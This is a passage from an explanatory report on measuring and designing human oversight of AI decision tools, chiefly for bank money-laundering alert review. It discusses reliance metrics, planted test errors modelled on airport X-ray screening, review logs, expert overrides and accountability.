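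relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose an analyst records a first answer on 100 alerts, and the tool is right on 90 of them. Her first answer matches the tool's on 80 of those 90. On the other ten, her first answer is wrong, and she switches to the tool's answer on six, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. The tool is wrong on the remaining ten alerts. She makes the same mistake on five of them. On the other five, her first answer is right, and she keeps it on three, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. Her simple shares, however, are 96% for accepting right outputs (86 of 90) and 30% for rejecting wrong ones (three of ten).

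The relative measures are the better guide to an interface because they measure how the advice affects her judgement. But they leave out the five alerts that she and the tool both got wrong, and those errors harm customers as much as any others. The bank should also track the simple share of wrong outputs rejected, which includes those five alerts.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 members of the public, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI judged half of the reviews correctly. When it highlighted the words behind its answer, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, which was only just significant, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off. People whose explanations included examples followed right advice more than those who saw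 only the features behind it, but they gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. An organisation that tracked only one of the two measures would have misjudged that design.

### Measuring how well experts detect errors

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the overseer's task of spotting errors. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are calculated with the usual formulas, counting a hit when the expert rejects a wrong output and a false alarm when she rejects a right one. According to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024), researchers already measure the performance of fingerprint and firearms examiners largely with models of this kind.

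Analyst B rejected 10 of 20 wrong outputs and 10 of 980 right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 1.2. A colleague who rejected 16 of the wrong outputs and 68 of the right ones would have the same d′ but a c of about 0.3. The colleague is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones but needs less evidence before objecting. If d′ is low, the bank should review the evidence shown on screen and the analysts' training. If d′ is fine but c is high, analysts notice problems but let them pass, and the cause may be override paperwork or fear of blame.

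All of this assumes an agreed definition of an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the method to unfair outputs, but only once the organisation has chosen a standard of fairness. Errors are also hard to define in drafted text. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have built their measures mostly for outputs that a person can accept or reject, whereas a generated text often has no single right version. A bank can partly get round this by checking individual statements, for example by seeing whether the analyst corrects a figure that the tool has inflated in a narrative.

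Raees and Papangelis also note that most experiments measure reliance in one-off interactions, so they can't show how it changes as people get used to a tool. A bank could track this change by repeating the same measurements every quarter.

### Planted errors at the airport

To calculate any of these figures, the bank needs alerts whose right answer it already knows. Airports faced the same problem, since real bombs are too rare to show how well security staff would spot one. Many now use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system tells her at once whether the item was a projection.

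Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these items predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is the best reason to think that planted errors measure real performance, although an earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

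A bank can copy the method by placing outputs known to be wrong in the queue. One planted alert might carry a "benign" recommendation for an account that empties within a day of every deposit, and another might carry an "escalate" recommendation for an ordinary house sale. The bank can take these from a library of agreed cases, which it can also use to test the tool. It should also plant outputs known to be correct. As Buser and colleagues explain, projecting threats into images of passengers' bags measures only hits, and an airport needs images known to be harmless to measure false alarms.

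Baggage screening is a much simpler task than investigating a customer, because the screener looks for an object while the analyst has to weigh an account of someone's behaviour. The method should also work for customer investigations, but the airport's numbers may not apply to them.

### How many planted errors does a bank need?

If analysts catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. The bank can conclude that they miss many errors, but not whether the true share missed is closer to a fifth or a half. If the same analysts wrongly reject 5 of 50 planted correct outputs, their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 and their response bias (c) is about 0.4.

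Comparing two interfaces takes far more planted errors. The next table shows how many are needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True share caught with each interface | Planted errors needed per interface |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | About 60 |
| 70% and 80% | About 290 |
| 70% and 75% | About 1,250 |

An analyst who handles 20 alerts a day, 3% of them planted errors, sees about three planted errors a week. Twenty analysts see about 60, so the bank could distinguish a 70% detection rate from an 80% one in roughly ten weeks. The test would actually need somewhat more errors than this, because two errors seen by the same analyst provide less information than two seen by different analysts. Having every analyst use both interfaces, in random order, would reduce the number of extra errors needed.

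Scoring individuals is much slower. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only when the items were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how the reliability r changes when a test becomes k times as long:

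new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. At three items a week, a bank would need 33 weeks to reach 0.7, more than a year to reach 0.8 and about two and a half years to reach 0.9. By then the tool, and perhaps the analyst's job, would have changed. A bank can therefore learn a good deal about its teams and screens from planted errors, but little about one analyst in one quarter.

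### Do rare errors escape attention?

People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this to a shift in how people tend to respond. In this report's terms, the criterion rises, so a screener who hasn't seen a weapon for months needs more evidence before she stops a bag.

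Airports project fake threats into X-ray images partly because screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. Planting errors in an AI tool's outputs may likewise raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. If a bank's tool errs on 2% of alerts and the bank plants errors in another 3%, analysts meet errors about two and a half times as often and may catch more of them. If the bank then stopped planting errors, its last measurement would be too optimistic. The bank should keep planting errors at a steady rate and watch whether analysts also begin to reject more correct outputs.

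Attention can also fade within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, describes a study in which busy airport screeners' hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. A bank should spread its planted errors across the day and compare morning results with late-afternoon ones. The catch rate alone won't explain a decline, but signal detection theory can separate the possible causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate*. Late in the day, an analyst may be worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or she may need more evidence before she goes to the trouble of overriding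 one.

### Planting errors without causing harm

Analysts must not be able to recognise the planted alerts. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that when 51 screeners at one airport rated a sample of 600 projected images, 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would put it. Staff who learn to spot such images can score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

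For a bank, the most realistic test alerts are copies of the tool's past mistakes, with names, dates and account numbers changed consistently. The customers in these alerts also have to appear in the systems that analysts search, because an analyst who finds no record will know that the alert is a test.

A planted case must also never lead to real action. The safest source is a copy of a finished case, because no customer is waiting for the outcome. The copy should carry a hidden mark that stops the software from filing a report, freezing an account or sending a message to a branch. A second employee should check regularly that every planted case has left the queue. Hospitals can do the same with archived scans.

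Changing the recommendation on a live alert is riskier. The bank could report an innocent customer or miss a filing deadline, and the false narrative might stay in the customer's file. If a bank does this anyway, it should reveal the change as soon as the analyst decides, and have her decide again with the genuine output before the bank sends anything out. Similarly, when an airport screener finds a projected item, she has to examine the bag again without it.

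Planting errors deceives staff and takes up their time. The bank should tell analysts in advance that it plants errors, how often, and who sees the results. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the projections. Analysts also benefit, because immediate feedback shows them whether they were right, which they seldom learn from real alerts.

### What should the review log contain?

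A log covers all of an analyst's work, whereas planted errors test only a sample of it. The software can record most of the log entries as she works, with no extra effort from her.

| Entry | What the bank can learn | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened, with times | Whether she had the means to form her own view | She may open a page without reading it |
| Her first answer, and when the output appeared | Whether the output changed her mind, and for better or worse | She may click anything to reach the output |
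| The output as displayed, and the tool's version | Which errors began after an update | She may not have noticed what was on the screen |
| Reasons for agreeing or overriding | Which facts she relied on | She may paste in a stock sentence |
| Changes to the drafted narrative | Whether she corrects false or inflated statements | An unchanged draft may be right |
| Later outcomes | Whether the decision was sound | The bank seldom learns the truth about closed alerts |

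The order of the first two events matters most because, without it, the bank can't calculate Schemmer and colleagues' measures or tell independent agreement from copying.

The bank can improve the last entry by reopening a random sample of alerts, including closed ones, and giving them to a reviewer who sees neither the tool's output nor the first analyst's decision. The reviewer can make the same mistake as the analyst, but the second review finds real errors of kinds nobody thought to plant.

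### Isn't this surveillance?

Analysts have good reason to be wary of a system that records every page they open and secretly tests them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on projected items, and many require those who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. An analyst who expects similar treatment may open every document just so that the system logs it, or override borderline outputs in case they are planted, which would improve her figures but make her decisions worse.

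Chance also makes individual scores unfair. Suppose 25 equally good analysts each catch 80% of planted errors in the long run. If each sees ten planted errors, about three of the analysts will catch six or fewer by chance, and a manager who sent them for retraining would be mistaking bad luck for lack of skill.

The objection has limits. If one analyst really does accept nearly everything the AI suggests, customers suffer, and a bank that refused ever to look at individual results would be choosing not to find out. A reasonable compromise is to report results by team and by interface, and to look at individuals only after enough cases to be fairly sure of the result. If an analyst's results are poor, the bank should first offer help with the work. The log should record actions on the case, but not webcam footage, keystrokes or breaks. People outside the analyst's chain of command should hold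 the detailed records, and she should be able to see her own.

### Three months with eight tutors

A bored or discouraged reviewer may stop trying, and tests and logs don't show what it is like to do this work week after week. Faas and colleagues followed tutors who each reviewed at least five conversations a week from a statistics course with 159 students and wrote feedback on how the AI assistant should have behaved. After two months, the researchers made six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks.

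| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Among the most valued; made the work less repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Among the most valued; created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to arrange talks with colleagues |
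| Messages to students | Allowed more targeted corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted continuous changes |

Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. They still doubted, with good reason, that their feedback mattered. It changed the assistant's behaviour only once in three months, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can compensate if overseers' reports aren't connected to what the system does.

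The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide what the assistant should do before anyone can count the errors that reviewers miss.

The study didn't measure whether the changes helped tutors catch more errors. With eight participants and a few weeks of use at the end of term, it is better evidence of what discourages reviewers than of what makes them effective. A bank could easily apply its main lesson by telling an analyst each month how many of her overrides a second reviewer agreed with, and what the model's developers changed because of them.

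### Do experts lose skill?

An expert who rarely works without the tool may become less able to do so. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial operators in 1983, pointing out that skills deteriorate when people don't use them.

Few long studies follow people using AI in their jobs. Faas and colleagues cite a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology by Ehsan and colleagues as a rare example. They report that it describes a decline in workers' mastery and autonomy. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance rarely measure loss of skill.

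A bank wouldn't see its analysts' ability decline in its ordinary results, because the tool can keep total accuracy high. The decline would show in the errors analysts no longer catch. The bank can get an early warning from analysts' first answers, which are already in the log. If their first answers on cases with known outcomes were right 80% of the time last year and 70% this year, they are getting worse at the job, however accurate their final decisions are. The bank would need about 290 such cases in each year to detect a drop of that size reliably. Having analysts regularly work on alerts without the tool would give them practice and let the bank measure their ability.

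New staff need a different comparison. Some of the tutors in Faas and colleagues' study valued what they learned from the assistant's conversations, but the researchers warn that this can make an overseer's judgement depend on the system she is supposed to assess. A junior analyst who learned the job from the tool's narratives may miss the same things the tool misses. Her own record would show no decline, because she has no earlier skill to lose. The bank should compare her with colleagues who learned to investigate customers before the tool arrived, giving them all the same cases to work on without it.

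## Should the expert have the last word when the model is more accurate?

A bank that plants errors and keeps a good log may find that its tool is right more often than its analysts, and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. It then has to decide whether analysts should still be able to override the tool. On accuracy alone, the answer would often be no. The case for giving the expert the last word is strongest when she knows something the model doesn't, or when the decision involves a value judgement that somebody must be able to defend.

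### When does an override improve a decision?

Suppose a tool is right on 900 of 1,000 alerts and an analyst working alone is right on 800. Each alert ends in a report or a closure, and the analyst's mistakes are independent of the tool's.

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The analyst and the model disagree on 260 alerts, and the analyst is right on only 80 of them (31%). The bank gets 800 decisions right if she always acts on her own answer, and 900 if it always uses the model's. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 980. The analyst could therefore add 80 correct decisions to the model's 900, but only if she can tell which 80 of the 260 alerts she is right about. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them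 are right.

### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, people using AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People using AI beat people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, but fell short of the better performer by 0.23. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46.

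One of the experiments used the same procedure and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing input from the AI, as in most regulated decisions.

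These studies predate most work on language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the result closely matches the earlier one, which people compiled from almost entirely different studies.

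If the law requires a person to decide, AI should be judged by whether it helps that person decide better than they would alone, and it clearly does. That is a good reason to give a bank's analyst the tool, but it doesn't show that the law is right to require a human decision.

### Bail judges and their overrides

Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real decisions by bail judges in a large US city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. The law required them to consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

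A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she thinks its prediction is wrong. To avoid counting that preference as an error, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained, and the researchers used those outcomes to estimate the missing ones.

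Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a rise of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges had no more experience than the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered, while the less successful judges gave more weight to race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

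Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate, and they make decisions fairer only if the people who use them are fairer than the model. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in releases. The Allegheny County screeners instead narrowed the gap their algorithm would have produced.

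### Would better advice or more control help?

Agarwal and co-authors found in 2023 that good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image.

A more accurate tool may make the reviewer perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

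Organisations sometimes allow overrides because staff are more willing to use a tool they can correct. Sele and Chugunova tested this on 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. They chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from other people, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points.

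The students' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. An override used this way is a poor safeguard against large errors.

The students probably had no information about each person that the model lacked, so they had little to contribute. The higher uptake also brought no benefit in this experiment, because the alternative was equally accurate. If a bank's analysts would otherwise ignore a good tool, the benefit of getting them to use it could outweigh the accuracy lost to their adjustments.

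### What does Microsoft's diagnosis study show?

It is now much less reasonable to assume that software can score a case but only a person can investigate it. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinicians, selects questions about the patient's history, orders tests, and updates its hypotheses as results come in.

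The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions into interactive exercises. The AI and the physicians began with limited information and could request more. One AI system answered their requests from the original records, and another marked their diagnoses. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the results:

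| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% (with reference materials) |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The published cases were unusually hard, and a hospital would send many such patients to a specialist. But the AI also had a large advantage on the emergency cases, which were more typical. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model diagnosed better than doctors in a separate study of real emergency patients. That model used only text, without the sounds, images and body language that doctors also rely on.

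The bank analyst investigates step by step too, so a system that does this well in medicine might well do it in a bank. There are still good reasons to test it on alerts before giving it the last word:

- Each medical case had a documented diagnosis to mark the answer against. The bank seldom learns whether a closed alert involved a crime.
- The published cases all concerned people who were ill. Most alerts concern innocent customers, so the bank needs to know how often the system would accuse them.
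- The answers to the AI's questions came from genuine records. A money launderer may forge an invoice, and will change his methods if he learns how the system works.
- A diagnosis is a fact about the patient. "Reason to suspect" is a legal standard, and somebody has to decide how much evidence meets it.

The bank can deal with the first two by testing the system on a set of agreed cases that includes many innocent customers. Forged documents are a problem for analysts too. Greater accuracy alone won't remove the obstacle posed by the legal standard.

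### Facts the model lacks

Like the Allegheny screeners, the successful bail judges had information that the algorithm didn't. But having such information is not enough, because the unsuccessful judges also had it but gave weight to the wrong facts.

A bank could therefore let analysts override the tool only when they can name a relevant fact that it didn't have, such as a letter from the sports club confirming that the customer is its treasurer. Suppose the analyst in the example of 1,000 alerts does this on 60 of them and is right on 50. She adds 50 correct decisions and loses 10, so the total rises from 900 to 940. This rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which a bank should normally avoid. It is justified only if the bank has measured its analysts' unrestricted overrides and found that they do harm.

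This argument for the expert will weaken as tools become able to read more of the file. A language model, for example, can read a letter from a sports club that a conventional risk model can't. The expert keeps an advantage when the file is wrong or lacks a fact that she has to find.

The arithmetic also assumes only two possible outcomes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that with more than two, a person and an AI together may choose an answer that neither would have proposed alone. The sepsis physicians who adapted weak advice seem to have done this.

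### Judgement as well as prediction

Under the law, bail decisions are close to pure predictions, but many other regulated decisions are not. The $10,000 limit for reporting cash is a rule that software can apply, whereas "reason to suspect" is a standard that somebody has to interpret in each case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that we may want decision-makers to follow a rule in most cases but apply a standard in others, particularly when morally relevant information is missing from the algorithm's training data.

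A bail recommendation combines a prediction of risk with someone's choice of how much risk justifies detention. A judge can therefore accept a tool's risk estimate and still reasonably reject its recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool and suggested that the tool's recommendations might be harsher than necessary.

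But if each analyst makes her own value judgement about how much suspicion is enough, two customers with identical payments may get different outcomes. A bank that thinks its threshold is too low should raise it for everyone. The analyst's judgement is more useful in cases that the bank didn't anticipate when it set the threshold.

### The same mistake thousands of times

A single model that handles every case repeats its mistakes in every similar case. If it wrongly flags sports club treasurers as money mules, it does so at every branch. Fifty analysts would make mistakes too, but some of them would probably recognize a treasurer's account.

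Suppose a process handles n cases, each with a chance p of error, and the errors on any two cases have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total number of errors is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 10,000 cases and a 5% chance of error in each, the bank should expect 500 errors whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, so the total will nearly always be close to 500. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 219, and the bank is far more likely to have a year with hundreds more errors than expected. A criminal who finds a gap in the model can also use it repeatedly.

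This is a strong argument for having someone look for patterns in the model's errors, but a weaker one for having a person decide every case. Analysts who follow the same manual and read the same AI-written narratives will also share many mistakes. Once the bank finds a mistake in the model, it can fix the problem everywhere at once, which is much harder with fifty people.

### Who can give reasons?

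A person refused a benefit needs reasons to challenge the refusal, and the model's general accuracy is not a reason they can challenge. If an official has read the file, the claimant can point to a fact the official misunderstood and ask for the decision to be reconsidered. An accurate system that gives no reasons would make fewer mistakes, but the people it wrongly refused might have no way to correct the error.

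Software can now draft reasons too, but an expert can take responsibility for them and has the power to change the outcome. The expert doesn't have to make the original decision. An agency could automate its first decisions and put its best staff on appeals, provided people receive clear notice and actually appeal. The questionnaires that Michigan sent to abandoned online accounts show how easily this can fail.

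This argument is weaker for the bank analyst because the bank can't tell the customer about a report. A customer who can't object depends more on the analyst to look for an innocent explanation.

### Who takes the blame?

Critics of human review think it often protects the organisation, not the public. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An analyst who has two minutes per alert and signs a report based on a false narrative is in this position.

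Evidence from bail decisions suggests that recommendations can also shield decision-makers from blame. Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that some of the blame for a mistake would fall on the recommendation instead of the judge.

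These accounts are compatible if a person risks more by departing from the tool than by following it, as she does at the bank, where blame is one-sided. An operator who follows a tool can still become a crumple zone if her employer insists that it was only advice. The bank can reduce both problems by specifying in writing, in advance, what its analyst is responsible for. She could be responsible for reading the payments and recording honest reasons, while whoever bought the tool and set her quota is responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

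Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency facing objections to its algorithm can reply that a person makes the final decision. For example, in response to the worry that its screening tool would determine outcomes, Allegheny County stressed that supervisors had "full discretion". Green wants agencies to show evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt it.

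Allegheny's screeners caught many faulty scores, so Green's claim that people can't do the job is too general. But the county's promise that screeners would have discretion was not evidence that they could catch errors, and Green's demand for proof before adoption would distinguish Allegheny from Cigna.

### Is a supported decision still the expert's own?

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: *accountability* (who is to blame?), *answerability* (who can justify the decision?) and *attributability* (whose decision was it?). In his example, a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank applicants. She values diversity and team spirit and distrusts workaholics, but doesn't know how the tool weighs experience against education or other skills. If she follows its ranking, the decision is less hers because it reflects values she never endorsed. This is true even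 if the tool made no error and she is willing to take the blame.

On this view, even if the tool happens to share Susan's values, the designer should show her the value judgements built into the ranking so that she can accept or reject them, or let her change the weights. Removing the recommendation only partly solves the problem. Zeiser argues that purely descriptive information can also undermine her ownership of the decision.

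Whether this matters depends on whose values the decision should reflect. A private recruiter has some freedom to choose what she values in a colleague, but a benefits official should apply the legislature's values, not her own, and the bank analyst should apply the law and the bank's policy. Answerability is the better test for the official and the analyst. The analyst doesn't need to have chosen the threshold herself if she can explain why it was set at that level and why this customer exceeds it.

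In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human control focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person whose life it affects. Ji thinks the central question is whether that person can still understand, question and reshape the decision. A tool might leave a caseworker in full control while the family she assesses has no say. When an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, Ji wants organisations not only to reverse it but also to acknowledge and make up for the opportunities people lost.

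The objection applies to most experiments on interfaces, which measured what reviewers did but seldom what happened to the people they judged. In Michigan, telling people clearly what they were accused of and giving them a fair chance to reply might have prevented more harm than a better screen for staff. But Ji makes a philosophical argument and doesn't test any safeguard. A chance to reply also can't replace the expert where secrecy is necessary, as in money-laundering cases.

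### Accountability for the whole system

Financial supervisors have begun to doubt whether reviewing individual outputs is enough to manage the risks of generative AI. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered the practice inadequate in May 2026. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would for a process without AI.

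*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants raised similar doubts, telling the Bank of England that existing controls were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes.

Under this approach, a named executive at the bank would be accountable for how many criminals the whole process misses and how many innocent customers it reports. She could not defend a bad result by pointing to the analyst's signature, because she would also be accountable for the analyst's workload and screen. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already defines an AI system for testing purposes as including the model, its context, its input and output controls, and "human in the loop considerations", according to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks as regulators shift from warnings*.

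An executive accountable for a system that handles a million alerts can't answer for each one. If the system meets its targets, a wrongly reported customer counts as part of an acceptable error rate. Someone still needs the authority to correct individual cases, so accountability for the system should supplement individual review, at least where a mistake can seriously harm someone.

### How should people and AI divide the work?

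An alternative to giving a person the last word on every case is to divide the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of the two performed better when each handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

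| Way to divide the work | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By case type | The tool decides types of case on which it has proved more accurate | An unusual case may be sorted into the wrong type |
| By confidence | The tool decides when it is confident, and a person decides the rest | Nobody sees confident mistakes |
| By stakes | A person makes any decision that could seriously harm someone | High stakes don't make people more accurate |
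| AI checks the human | A person decides, and a second reviewer examines cases where the tool disagrees | Mistakes that the person and tool share go unnoticed |

#### By case type

With equal numbers of hotel reviews and birds, the AI alone would be right 73% of the time, and people with AI 79.5%. If the AI handled the reviews alone and people used it for the birds, accuracy would be 81.5%. Agarwal and co-authors similarly concluded that, unless radiologists learn to use predictions better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI. A bank could let software close alerts about house sales with matching documents and send complicated business accounts to its analysts.

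#### By confidence

An abstention threshold determines which cases go to the analyst, but the cases that are hard for the tool may also be hard for her. If the tool is right on 60% of the cases below the threshold, passing them on improves accuracy only if she is right on more than 60% of those same cases. She may not be, even though she averages 80% across all alerts.

#### By stakes

An agency could let software grant benefits but leave every refusal to an official. The argument for this rests mostly on fairness and the duty to give reasons, since the seriousness of a refusal doesn't make the official better informed. The arrangement also works only if the official has time to make the decision. Cigna divided its claims this way, but its doctors signed the denials in batches.

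A bank could also give more discretion to analysts with a good record of overrides. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone, because the best judges improve on the algorithm while most would do better to follow it. But a bank may need more than a year of planted errors to score one analyst reliably, and customers might object if their outcome depended on how much discretion their analyst had earned.

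#### AI checks the human

Here the analyst decides before seeing the tool's output, and a second reviewer examines only the disagreements. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the analyst and the tool agree on 740 and are right on 720 of those. If the second reviewer resolves 80% of the 260 disagreements correctly, the bank gets 928 decisions right, compared with 900 for the tool alone. The reviewer has to resolve more than 69% of the disagreements correctly for this design to be more accurate than the tool alone. She should see both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the tool, so that she doesn't favor the software or her colleague by default.

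Most of this gain disappears if the analyst and the tool tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they are both wrong on 60 alerts instead of 20, but their individual accuracy is unchanged. They then disagree on only 180 alerts, and the same second reviewer brings the total to 904, barely more than the tool achieves alone. Adding another AI model as a checker may not help much, since Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. The bank would do better to also send the second reviewer a random sample of the cases where the analyst and the tool agree, because those cases include all 60 shared mistakes.
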